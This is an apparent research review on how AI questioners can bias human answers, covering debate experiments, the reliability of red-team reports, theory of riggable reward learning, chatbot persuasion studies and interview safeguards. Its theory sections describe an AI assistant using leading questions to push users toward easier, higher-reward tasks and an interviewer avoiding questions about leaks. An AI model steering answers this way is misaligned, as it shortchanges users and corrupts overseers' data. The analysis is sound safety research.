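### One adviser or two debaters

In a debate experiment, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. Researchers usually compare this with a single AI adviser that argues for one answer, which is right half of the time. The comparison shows how one-sided and two-sided input affect a person's judgement. It is relevant here because a leading question is a mild form of one-sided input, although neither setup is an interview and any questions come from the person.

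Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptics. AI debates raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a single AI adviser went from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among people with mainstream views, accuracy was 71% after debates and 56% after the adviser. Among sceptics, it was 69% and 64%, which is not a significant difference. The same 68 people did all 896 sessions, so the sessions provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

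The adviser barely changed average accuracy because two large effects nearly cancelled out. The paper's breakdown by session implies that accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the adviser argued for the right answer and fell from 61% to 37% when it argued for the wrong one.

These figures also suggest why Recchia and colleagues found no overall benefit from showing both sides. Hearing both sides protects people when the adviser is wrong, but it also exposes them to the case against the adviser when it is right. If the adviser had been right three-quarters of the time, as the models in that study were, and people had reacted to it in the same way, they would have scored about 72%, slightly better than after a debate. On these numbers, debate gives higher scores only if the adviser is right less than about 70% of the time.

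The most recent of these experiments used stronger debaters and more obscure facts. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic airliners. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate, a significant gain. Among people who had a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

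Those numbers are weaker evidence against the single adviser than they seem. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. The groups finished nine points apart, which could easily happen by chance with roughly 100 people in each experiment. The groups also differed in more than the number of sides they heard, because the debate group read a transcript while people with an adviser had a conversation.

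Several other gains were not significant:

- In one experiment, people read a debate and then answered a question about a related point. They scored 58.4%, compared with 50.6% before the debate.
- People who were going to discuss a debate in a group went from 52.0% to 63.0% after reading it. The discussion itself added nothing.
- People who were going to discuss it with two AI models went from 50.5% to 54.3%.

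Combining individual answers by majority vote did give a significant gain, from 43.1% to 62.5%, but Carro and colleagues found this by reanalysing answers they had already collected. They also found that confident answers were more reliable, as seems to be the case with eyewitnesses. People who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone.

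*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports experiments with AI judges instead of people. Debate helped only where the judge checked the critic's claims and didn't merely repeat them.

### What a tester reports

A red-teamer's report covers what they tried, what the system did, how severe the problem was and whether the attempt succeeded. The chat log records the attempt and the system's response fairly well, but severity and success are judgements, and people who read the same log often disagree about them.

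Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, asked 324 crowdworkers to make AI assistants behave badly. After each conversation, the testers rated their own success from 0 to 4, and by those ratings they succeeded about 35% of the time. Three reviewers then rated 1,000 of the conversations on the same scale. Agreement among the four raters was only 0.32, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no, and to 0.55 when they also left out the tester's own rating. The testers' ratings may have differed because they knew things that weren't in the log, such as what they were aiming for, or because they overrated their own success a little.

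The choice of measure also affected the conclusions. The testers' ratings showed no clear link between a model's size and how easy it was to attack. But when a separate model trained to recognise harmful replies did the scoring, larger assistants trained with RLHF appeared harder to attack than smaller ones. The testers may still have been right, because the developers had trained those assistants to do well on the same kind of score.

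Even trained people find it hard to rate severity consistently. *FIGS* (2026) had raters judge conversations for sycophancy and other faults. They gave exactly the same severity rating only 53 to 55% of the time. Their ratings were within one point of each other more than 91% of the time, but on a four-point scale random ratings would be that close about 63% of the time. Raters who agreed on the severity also largely agreed on which rules the AI system had broken, which suggests that they were clearer about what had happened than about how serious it was. A questioner could plausibly move someone with such doubts from "low" to "moderate".

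Clear rules don't ensure that raters agree. In *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), testers tried to make a chatbot break a specific rule and then said whether it had. Two other people rated each of the 8,360 conversations. Agreement between raters was 0.50 on a similar measure, and some of the disagreement arose because raters interpreted the instructions differently. For example, they disagreed about whether a fictional story containing harmful stereotypes broke the rule, and some blamed the tester for tricking the chatbot.

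Raters who belonged to the group a conversation targeted said the chatbot had broken the hate speech rule 50% of the time, compared with 41% for other raters. When two raters gave very different ratings, a third read both sets of reasons before deciding, so the third rater's verdict was considered but not independent of the first two.

"Did the attack succeed?" is ambiguous as well. Success can mean that the system did what the tester asked, or that its output could cause harm. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that is asked for fake news and writes an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla. The model complied, but the headline is unlikely to harm anyone. Of the 76 red-teaming papers reviewed in the study, 23 did not define harmfulness.

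Wan and colleagues then had eight automated judges assess the same 1,040 replies from two models. For a single model, the share of attacks counted as successful ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge. One of the researchers had labelled 48 replies as successes, and the eight judges disagreed among themselves about 39 of those. One judge rated Llama-3 the more vulnerable of the two models and another rated it the less vulnerable, though only the first difference was significant after correction for multiple tests. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that a single person's labels aren't a firm standard either. If published studies often leave success undefined, a tester answering a quick question about it will probably have to guess what the questioner means.

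### What a leading debrief could change

No published experiment seems to have had an AI system question testers in different ways and then compared their reports. The nearest work differs in important ways. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) used ChatGPT to interview software practitioners, with instructions to avoid judgmental language and to ask for concrete examples when an answer was vague, but the interviews were about how people work and didn't follow a test. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), human researchers interviewed 22 people who worked on red-teaming. They tied their questions to datasets and papers the interviewees had published, a sensible precaution against idealised accounts.

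AI systems already affect testers' reports by drafting them. *Beyond Automation* (2026) observed people doing penetration testing, which means trying to break into computer systems with the owner's permission. For one tester, the AI system described a suspected flaw in a password reset as an account takeover, although nobody had shown that a reset worked. Another tester who found the same flaw told the AI system to state that the attack was incomplete, and the report did. A third submitted a report that named the wrong machine as the source of stolen login details. A fourth had to remind the AI system to check for results from earlier in the session.

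These studies and those on witnesses and annotators provide only indirect evidence of how a leading debrief would affect a tester's report.

| Part of the report | What can check it | What a leading question might change |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester tried | The chat log, except for the tester's aim | The purpose the tester gives for an attempt |
| What the system did | The chat log, except for anything outside it | Details the tester has to infer, such as whether an address was real |
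| How severe it was | Other people's ratings, which often differ | The rating itself |
| Whether it succeeded | A written definition, if there is one | Which meaning of success the tester uses |

Severity ratings seem most at risk of distortion, because they can't be disproved from the log and even an honest second reviewer might differ by a point.

A tester might truthfully answer yes to "Did the chatbot do what you wanted?" and no to "Did you get anything harmful out of it?" about the same test. If the developer's database has only one field for success, the recorded result will depend on how the question was worded.

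A tester's account of what happened is better protected, but only if somebody checks it against the log. A question could still lead a tester to leave things out by keeping the conversation on the faults the developer expects. Ahmad and colleagues list questions that OpenAI uses to guide testing, including this one for medicine and law, "Do we see increased hallucination, particularly of citations?" The question is useful for suggesting where to look, but if an AI interviewer asked it after the testing, it would hint at the expected finding, and a tester who had found something else might not mention it. Ahmad and colleagues also point out that as models improve, people need more knowledge to judge how risky an output is. Testers who lack that knowledge will probably find it harder to resist a hint.

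A record of the tester's aim is easier to protect from distortion. Ganguli and colleagues had testers write a short description of their plan before each attack, so later questions couldn't alter that record. They also hid the model's identity from testers, so having heard that one model was safer was less likely to affect a tester's rating.

The experiment on clarifying questions suggests a further risk. Suppose an AI interviewer asks a tester about a street address that the chatbot printed, then drafts the tester's report. If the pattern in that experiment carries over, the tester will check the draft less carefully, especially the paragraph about the address. But the tester might care more about getting this draft right, because it describes their own work rather than giving advice about a lock.

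Researchers could test most of this fairly easily. They could give testers a chatbot with known faults, randomly assign them to an open or a leading debrief by an AI system, and compare each report with the chat log. The log would serve the same purpose as the film in Loftus's experiments. Researchers can't determine severity from a log, so they would have to compare the two groups' average severity ratings.

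## What theory says about a questioner that gains from the answer

A leading question can reverse a majority, whereas careless clicking usually only reduces the majority's lead. Suppose 45% of people truly prefer answer A and 55% prefer B. If a leading question moves 15% of B's supporters to A, A's share becomes 45 + 8.25 = 53.25%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the best-fitting value of A's reward minus B's then rises from about -0.20 to +0.13, so the reward model gives the higher reward to the answer that fewer people prefer.

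With 100 annotators, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so a careful developer would call the result a tie. With 10,000, it is about one point, and A looks like a clear winner.

Developers can write slanted questions by accident, but an AI system that scores higher when people give certain answers also has an incentive to slant its questions. Some theoretical work examines when that incentive exists.

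### Which parent to ask

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, studied agents that learn their goal while pursuing it. The goal is a reward function, which scores every outcome. The agent learns which goal is right partly from what people tell it, and is then scored by that goal. If one goal is easier to score well on, the agent gains when people name it.

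The main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking has a reward of 10 and medicine has a reward of 1. The kind of learning depends on what the parents would say.

| The parents' answers | Chance that the mother says "banker" | Chance that the father says "banker" | Kind of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| They always agree, but the child doesn't know on what | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
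| Each is equally likely to say either, whatever the other says | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and the child knows it | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

If the parents agree, asking either one reveals the same fact. If they answer independently, the child can't raise the odds of hearing "banker" by choosing whom to ask, but that choice still decides the career whenever the parents disagree. A child who already knows both answers can then pick the career by picking the parent, and learns almost nothing by asking.

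In symbols, let π be a policy, meaning the agent's rule for choosing actions, and let h be a history of everything the agent has done and observed. The learning process gives each goal R a probability P(R | h) after that history, so the average goal it has learned is e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h) R. The process is unriggable if

Σ_h P(h | π) e(h)

is the same for every policy, and riggable if it isn't. (The full definition applies this test from every point in the interaction, not only the start.) When there are just two different goals, an unriggable process is one in which nothing the agent does changes its overall chance of ending up with either.

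An uninfluenceable process meets a stricter condition,

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

where μ is a way the world might be and P(R | μ) is a fixed link from facts to goals. The agent's actions can teach it more about the world, but they can't change which goal the facts support. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable ones are influenceable.

Riggable learning can make an agent waste reward. Suppose asking the mother lowers the reward by one point whichever career follows. The child who knows both answers still asks her, because 10 - 1 = 9 is more than the 1 from asking the father.

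Armstrong and colleagues also trained a simulated robot by trial and error on a small grid, where money on one square and a stethoscope on another represented two careers, and each step carried a penalty of 0.1. When both parents would have said "doctor", the robot learned not to ask them. Until it asked, its scoring treated the two careers as equally likely to be right, so going straight for the money seemed worth 4.9. Under the goal its parents would have named, that route scored -0.1. An AI interviewer that benefited from a clean safety report could similarly avoid asking about leaks, and a reviewer who checked its questions for leading wording would find nothing wrong.

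### A leading question that pays

Now suppose an AI assistant can choose how to ask a question but not whom to ask. Someone gives it a long financial report, and it must find out whether they want a summary or a check of every figure. Summaries are easy and earn the assistant an average reward of 10, while checks are hard and earn 1. These numbers and the percentages that follow are only illustrative.

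Asked "Which would you like?", half of people choose the summary. Asked "You'd just like a quick summary, wouldn't you?", 80% do. The assistant's expected rewards are

neutral question: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5

leading question: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2

The leading question raises the reward by almost half, although the assistant is no better at either task. If the neutral answers showed what people really wanted, 30 in every 100 now get a summary when they needed a check. If those summaries are worth nothing, the real average falls to 0.5 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 5.2.

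The incentive depends on the gap between the two tasks' rewards, 10 and 1. If both tasks earned 5.5, the assistant would get 5.5 however it asked the question. Developers could try to even out the rewards, but they would need to know beforehand how well the system will do at each task, and its skills change during training.

A questioner that can choose its wording also has more ways to get the answer that benefits it. *Rigging is a form of wireheading*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a bot that earns reward by letting in users who enter the right password. If the bot can only send a fixed request for the password, it learns which users know it, but if it can send any message, it can tell everyone the password and then let them all in. Developers give a model the same freedom when they replace a fixed interview script with a model that writes its own questions.

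### Chess and the limits of averages

A developer who looks for rigging by checking whether the overall share of each answer has changed can miss it, as an example from Armstrong and colleagues shows. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the rewards, so that it is rewarded if the other side wins.

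Swapping leaves the chance of being rewarded for a white win at one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent should still swap, because losing a game of chess on purpose is much easier than winning one.

The assistant with the financial reports could do something similar. Suppose half of the reports are tidy and half are messy. The assistant could steer people with messy reports towards summaries, and people with tidy reports, whose figures are easy to check, towards checks. Half of people would still ask for summaries and half for checks, as they would have after a neutral question, but many would get the wrong one. A developer would have to compare answers within each kind of report to find this.

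*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* describes processes that are unriggable but influenceable as unstable, because they generally become riggable once the agent can get extra information. Suppose the child whose parents answer independently overhears that the mother favours banking. Asking her now guarantees the answer "banker", while the father's answer is still uncertain, so the process has become riggable. An AI system that has read a user's earlier conversations often has similar information about how the user will answer.

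### Learning from what the person would have said

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate their proposed remedy with a goal written on a note in an envelope. An agent that has to pursue whatever goal somebody put in the envelope an hour ago can't influence the goal, but one that has to pursue whatever the envelope will contain in an hour can write the goal itself. If the agent instead has to pursue what somebody would have written if the agent had not been switched on, it gains nothing by writing its own note, because that note is no evidence of what the person would have written.

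Formally, the designer picks a default policy π₀ and sets

P(R | μ) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, μ) P(R | h)

so the goal depends on the facts and on the default policy, but not on what the agent really does. For an interviewer, the natural default is to ask a neutral question. The system then has to serve the answer that the person would have given to that question, whatever they say in the actual conversation.

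With this rule, the assistant in the financial reports example does better by asking a neutral question than a leading one. Of the 80 people who say "summary" after the leading question, 50 would have said so anyway and 30 wouldn't. The assistant can't tell them apart, so it does best by giving all 80 a summary, and it averages 5.2. With a neutral question, it learns what each person would have said without being led, and it averages 5.5.

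Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, compare this remedy with another, which treats each answer as evidence about a fixed preference. With the same numbers, an answer of "summary" to a leading question would be only 50/80 = 62.5% likely to reflect a real preference. But designers have to tell the system how people respond to each kind of question, and if they get this wrong, the system will misinterpret the answers. This is hard to get right, since even a wording that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose carefully didn't have the effect they intended.

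Designers don't need to supply that model for the envelope remedy, because the system can learn to predict the neutral answer. According to Everitt and colleagues, this works if the process that produces people's answers is stable, can be learned, and is the same in the real and the imagined conversation. Developers could help by asking a random sample of people the neutral question, though the resulting predictions would be much more accurate for a group than for one unusual person.

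Both remedies leave the system with an incentive to get more information, which is usually good but could lead it to interrogate people. The envelope remedy can also exclude real corrections. A tester might remember a second leak only after a fair follow-up question. A system that applied the rule strictly would disregard that leak, because the tester wouldn't have mentioned it in reply to the default question. To avoid this, the default would have to include fair follow-ups, which are harder to specify than a single question.

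### When no earlier answer exists

The remedy assumes that there is a neutral answer to predict. This is reasonable for a report of an event, because the chatbot either printed an address or didn't, and the tester has some memory of it before anyone asks. The assumption is harder to defend for preferences, because people may form them only when someone asks. Ghafouri and colleagues cite evidence that people respond differently to the same treatment when it is described as having a "90% survival rate" rather than a "10% mortality rate". Both descriptions are accurate and neither presupposes anything false, so it is unclear which one is neutral.

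Asking twice doesn't settle what someone prefers either. In *A small example of one-step hypotheticals* (2019), Stuart Armstrong considers an agent that learns someone's attitude to a violin by asking hypothetical questions. It could ask one or perhaps two before the attitude changed and tainted later answers. A reader replied that the earlier answers might be the tainted ones, since people often understand a subject better after thinking about it more. Another reader, commenting on *One step hypotheticals*, asked whether such questions reveal hidden preferences or force a choice that the person then sticks to. The reader could imagine giving a random answer about the rights of a Neanderthal tribe and later finding reasons for it.

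*Constructive Alignment* (2026) concludes that if interaction constructs preferences, an AI system helps produce the signals that developers optimise it for. This is a serious objection to any claim that the neutral answer is the true one, but a weaker objection to the remedy, which only needs a prediction of what somebody would say to a particular wording. People do answer such questions, even if they had no view beforehand, and fixing the wording in advance still stops the system from gaining by changing it. The remedy can't show that the developer chose the right wording, so some of the power to shape the answer passes from the system to the developer.

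Preferences that a system hasn't influenced may also be a poor guide. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, discuss a similar remedy, which judges a system by the preferences people would have had without it. They borrow the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his uninfluenced ambition would push him into that life. A system held to this standard would also not try to help people reach better views than they would have reached alone, as a tutor or therapist does. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such standards and find that each either encourages some undesirable influence or is so cautious that the best policy is often to do nothing.

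### Which systems the theory describes

The theory of rigging applies to a system that learns its goal and pursues it in what Armstrong and colleagues call "one life". They note that developers usually separate learning the goal from pursuing it. Everitt and colleagues also model learning during use. They expect many of their results to carry over in some form to systems that gather data first and train later, but they don't work this out.

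| Arrangement | Does the system gain by influencing which goal it learns? |
|---|---|
| People label replies on a fixed screen, and developers then train a model on the finished reward model | No, because the labels are complete before that training starts |
| An AI system interviews people, and nobody trains it on the results | No, though it may still lead out of habit |
| An assistant asks what a user wants, acts on the reply, and training rewards it for the user's rating | Yes |
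| A model keeps training on ratings from the people it talks to | Yes, if training rewards earlier messages for later ratings |
| Each version of a model interviews people to produce data for the next | Only if training rewards a version for its successor's results |

The most worrying case is the assistant that asks a clarifying question. It learns the goal from one message and pursues it in the next, and a single rating at the end rewards both. Shortening the period over which training counts rewards is unlikely to help, because a leading question is rewarded within minutes. That limit works better against slower kinds of influence. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a system that shows a man conspiracy theories loses 100 points at first and earns 100 at each later step, so it gains overall only from the third step on.

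Ordinary RLHF can reward another kind of influence. Carroll and colleagues point out that because annotators judge a reply after reading it, training may teach a model to win them over by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. The content of such replies biases the labels, even if the annotation screen asks a neutral question.

An assistant could learn to ask leading questions without understanding any of this, because training will make such questions more common if they happen to come before high ratings. But the theory assumes an agent that already knows the relevant probabilities and picks the best policy. Real training may never find the wording that raises ratings, or other parts of it may discourage leading questions. The calculation of 8.2 against 5.5 therefore shows the direction of the incentive but doesn't measure how many assistants have learned to ask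 leading questions.

Removing the pressure completely also has a drawback, because most developers would want to keep the ability to correct a system later. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so designers of an unriggable one must settle a great deal in advance.

### How far a chatbot can move people

A system that gains from an answer can do harm only if it can change what people say. Chatbots can be persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 6,923 people in which AI systems and humans argued for positions on British policy. On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI systems moved people's agreement by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. In a further test, the AI systems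 raised donations to charity by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for canvassers.

Much of the AI systems' advantage seems to come from the volume of what they wrote. Their replies ran to nearly 300 words, and they made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held an AI system to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practised against AI. An interviewer that asks short questions gives up most of this advantage, but one that does as well as a trained debater could still do harm. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

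People in these experiments had agreed to discuss the policy. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested covert persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. Its 3,160 participants received a custom-built assistant. For eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, though the true figure could be zero, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

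One reason is that 40% of the covert group never encountered the argument. Even among people who did, the estimated effect was far smaller than that of the open conversation. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. Users also rated the covert assistant as slightly more biased and were a little less willing to recommend it.

An AI interviewer falls between these conditions. Its slant may be hidden, but the subject is certain to come up because the interview is about it. In a smaller test that more closely resembles this situation, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with an assistant that was secretly either favourable or balanced. The favourable one shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the eight weeks of covert argument and half that of the open conversation. About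 three-fifths of the shift remained three weeks later.

In both studies, researchers instructed the chatbots to argue, so the results don't show that a system would learn to do so for reward. The studies also measured changes of opinion, but a leading question can change someone's answer without changing their opinion. Someone who says "summary" to be agreeable, while still thinking the figures need checking, has given the assistant the easier task.

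## Which interview safeguards carry over to AI-posed questions

Most safeguards from human interviewing still make sense when a machine asks the questions, and software can enforce several of them more reliably than interviewer training can. The weakest safeguards are those that rely on people to notice a mistake and object to it. Few experiments have compared AI interviews with and without a particular safeguard, so most of the evidence comes from studies of human interviewers, written forms and AI advice.

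| Safeguard | What it means with an AI questioner | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Free account first | The person answers before seeing any question, summary or label from the AI | Yes, though more as a record than as protection |
| Open prompts before closed ones | Developers fix the opening prompts and limit what the model can add | Yes, if the software enforces it |
| Permission to say "I don't know" | The interviewer accepts the answer and developers keep it in the data | Yes |
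| No confirmatory feedback | Every answer gets the same neutral reply | Needs changing, because chat models tend to agree with people |
| Blind questioner | A separate system asks, without the log or the developer's hypotheses | Yes, but an informed second stage has to follow |
| Both sides | The person considers reasons for each answer | For judgements, but not for memories |
| Full recording | Developers keep the questions and settings as well as the answers | Yes, and it gets easier |
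| "I wasn't there, so correct me" | True only if the system hasn't seen the log | Needs changing |
| Reading answers back | The person edits their own words | Fails as a request for approval |
| Rapport | Friendly conversation before the main questions | In part |

### A free account first

Filling in the Self-Administered Interview, a booklet that witnesses complete alone, is close to giving a free account to a machine. The booklet is based partly on the Cognitive Interview. According to *A meta-analytic review of the Self-Administered Interview* (2020), it brings out more correct and more incorrect details than other formats, and witnesses who complete it give fuller and more accurate accounts later.

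It is doubtful whether giving an early account protects witnesses from later suggestions. Gomes, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of response modality on witness statements*, showed 93 students a three-minute film of two men hiding a corpse. Two-thirds then completed an online version of the booklet. Four days later, all the students read a news report with eight false details, and three days after that they described the film again. Those who had given an early account recalled about 69 correct details, compared with 51 for the others. They also repeated fewer of the false details (0.6 compared with 0.9), but chance could explain that difference.

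Bird, Wiener and Attard-Johnson (2024), in *The Efficacy of the Self-Administered Interview in Minimising the Misinformation Effect*, also found that neither the booklet nor a plain written account protected people against misinformation. An earlier study, *Protecting against misleading post-event information with a self-administered interview* (2012), had found some protection. False information seems to mislead people more when it comes from another person than from a text. This might explain some of the failures, but it can't explain the result from Gomes and colleagues, who used a news report.

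Asking people specific questions about an event before they encounter false information can make them accept more of it, as experiments described in *The effect of testing can increase or decrease misinformation susceptibility* showed. But *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, which combines 432 studies, found that early testing made no significant difference.

Starting with a free account is useful mainly because it records what the person says before the interviewer suggests anything. Developers can compare later answers with it, but it has errors of its own. In the corpse experiment, 55% of the wrong details in the first account came up again a week later.

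### Answering before the AI does

Annotators can also choose their own labels before seeing the model's. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes how the language-learning company Duolingo used this order when labelling short sentences in 11 languages by what they suggest about the speaker, such as whether the speaker is a parent or a vegetarian. The researchers adopted it because of experiments like the one by Schroeder and colleagues on suggested labels, but they didn't test it against any other order.

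The annotators weren't fully independent of AI, because GPT-4o had helped with their guidelines. It suggested patterns it found in samples of labelled sentences, and language experts reviewed these and combined them into rules. If a rule reflects the cues the model associates with vegetarian speakers, an annotator who follows it will tend to agree with the model even without seeing its label.

Showing people the model's label afterwards can help them catch omissions. In the sentences that Gao and colleagues re-examined, the original annotators rarely applied a label wrongly but often missed about half of the sentences that deserved it. That overstates how much people miss in general, because the researchers picked many sentences on which the model and the annotators disagreed. A senior expert then reviewed some of the remaining disagreements and a random sample of the rest. Only the random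 sample would probably reveal mistakes that the annotator and the model shared.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether it matters if people make a judgement before or after seeing an AI's advice. Participants read witness statements and judged whether defendants were guilty, with advice from a supposed AI system that was wrong about the last of three cases. Their judgements were more accurate if they gave them before seeing the wrong advice. This is unsurprising, since the advice couldn't yet mislead them, but many real systems show the advice first. The researchers modelled the task on RisCanvi, which rates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials see its rating first and then confirm or change it, and they disagree with it only 3.2% of the time.

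Having people answer before they see an AI's suggestion doesn't stop them from deferring to it later. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts assessed samples alone and then again with AI advice. Their second assessments gave only slightly more weight to their own first judgement than to the AI's recommendation, and the AI's influence grew under time pressure. Deferring may be sensible if the AI is good at the task, but developers should store both answers, because the final one alone doesn't show what the person thought beforehand.

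The same concern applies to summaries. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people products with customer reviews and an AI summary of the reviews. The summary influenced people more when they saw it before the reviews, and they often underestimated its influence. An interviewer that opens by summarising a tester's session may well shape the tester's account too, and asking the tester afterwards probably won't reveal the effect.

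### Open prompts and "I don't know"

AI interviewers have asked mostly closed questions even when instructed to ask open ones, so developers shouldn't leave the choice of question type to the model. A developer using the platform built by Gårdhus and colleagues could write the first few prompts in advance as open questions and hold back closed ones until the person has nothing more to add.

Developers could also limit the model's follow-ups to words the person has already used, as the chatbot that asked about Mike did. That removes most of the risk, but the model then can't ask about anything the person has left out.

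An interviewer can give permission to say "I don't know" in one sentence, but also has to accept that answer. If a tester says they don't know whose address the chatbot printed and the interviewing model rephrases the question, the tester may think a guess would be more welcome. Before each follow-up, the platform checks whether the person has refused to answer, and if so, moves on. Developers could add a similar check for "I don't know".

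Developers also have to keep the "don't know" answers. Suppose 100 testers see the same address, and 12 say it's real, 6 say it's invented and 82 say they don't know. A developer who discards the "don't knows" will report that two-thirds of testers thought the address was real, although only 12 of the 100 did. The report will also omit the most useful finding, that somebody needs to check the address.

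Duolingo's annotators could flag unclear sentences, such as "I was vegetarian 10 years ago", and the team used recurring problems to improve the guidelines. But each label in the finished dataset is only yes or no, and where doubt remained, the reviewers kept the annotator's original choice. Someone training a model on those labels can't tell which ones the annotators were unsure about. Preference labels have the same problem when annotators have no real preference but the form doesn't allow a tie.

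### Neutral replies and a blind questioner

The rule against confirmatory feedback is hard to apply to chat models because they tend to agree with people and compliment them. Telling a model to stay neutral may work no better than telling it to ask open questions. A safer design would have ordinary software print the same short acknowledgement after every answer and have the model write only the next question. The question could still convey approval, as in "Given how serious that is, what happened next?" The interview will also feel colder, and some people may say less.

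A blind AI questioner is easier to arrange than a blind human one. Developers can leave their hypotheses and the chat log out of its instructions. Human interviewers can't forget what earlier witnesses told them, but developers can start each AI interview with a new copy that has no record of the previous ones.

The questioner should also be separate from the system under evaluation, and nobody should train the questioner to get favourable answers. Using another company's model would help, but the developer might not want to share unreleased test results. The developer could avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own computers, which the platform from Gårdhus and colleagues supports.

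However, a questioner that hasn't seen the log can't detect what the tester forgot to mention. The best compromise is probably to hold a blind interview, save it, and then ask questions based on the log. In that second stage, the tester should see the original output rather than an AI summary, which can leave out the most important event.

### When to present both sides

Presenting both sides suits questions that call for a judgement, such as how severe a fault is. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports an experiment with 290 people that compared an AI system that recommended an answer with one designed to help people weigh hypotheses. People were equally accurate with both, but recommendations led them to settle for less evidence and changed the kinds of mistakes they made. Experts were as susceptible as novices.

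An interviewer could ask a tester for the best reason to rate a fault low and the best reason to rate it high, in random order, before asking for the rating. In the debate experiments, hearing both sides protected people from bad advice but also made them less likely to follow good advice. This drawback matters less here because the interviewer gives no advice.

A two-sided question about a memory can do harm even if it sounds balanced. For example, "Was the address real or made up?" presupposes an address and leaves out "I don't know" as an answer. If the tester saw only a name, both options are misleading.

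### An interviewer that has read the log

Interviewers of children often explain that they weren't there when something happened, and ask the child to correct their mistakes. An AI interviewer that holds the chat log can't honestly say this. Its mistakes are also more dangerous, because a tester who thinks it has the log may mistake its errors for their own memories. Smołka and Rubínová (2026), in *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event*, cite research in which people were worse at tracking where their memories came from when the source of later information seemed more credible.

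The simplest solution is to withhold the log from the model during the first stage, so that it can truthfully say it hasn't read it. Saying so falsely would be worse than saying nothing, because it would deceive the tester and the model's questions might still reveal what it had read.

In the second stage, the interviewer could say that it has the log but may misread it, and that the log doesn't show what the tester intended or did elsewhere. It could also let the tester practise correcting it, as children do under the NICHD protocol when the interviewer gets their age wrong. It is unclear whether such practice helps adults contradict a machine.

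### Reading an answer back

Good interviewers often summarise an answer and ask whether they have it right. This is a weak check, because many people don't object when somebody misreports their choice. The annotators let 91% of swapped choices pass, perhaps because they didn't care much about chatbot replies, but people also miss swaps in a task that resembles police work.

In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2018) had 119 students watch four films of minor crimes and try to pick out each culprit from photographs. Two days later, the students had to explain their decisions as if to a judge. For two of the films, the researchers showed them a face they hadn't chosen. The students objected at once to only 19% of these swaps. By the end they had detected 61% of the swaps, but mostly after a questionnaire told them that some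 people's choices had been altered.

Warning the students that procedural errors can happen didn't increase the total, but students warned beforehand did object sooner. The paper's statistical model implies that they challenged about 31% of swaps immediately, compared with 14 to 19% in the three groups not yet warned. The difference from the group that was never warned could be due to chance, however, so this is weak support for warning people before a read-back.

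A drop in confidence may be a better signal. Students' confidence fell from 69% to 44% when they saw a face they hadn't chosen, but only from 71% to 66% when they saw the one they had. Some of the larger drop must come from students who spotted the swap, so it might be smaller in those who didn't. An interviewer could ask people how sure they are when they first answer and again after the read-back, and treat a large drop as a reason to check.

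People are better at catching errors in their recorded accounts when they get several chances and have to work with the text. *Self-delivered misinformation* made three changes to people's own earlier accounts, and almost everyone noticed or corrected at least one. An AI interviewer can avoid paraphrasing errors by showing people their exact words and asking them to edit the text. Developers should not treat an unedited answer as confirmed.

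### Rapport

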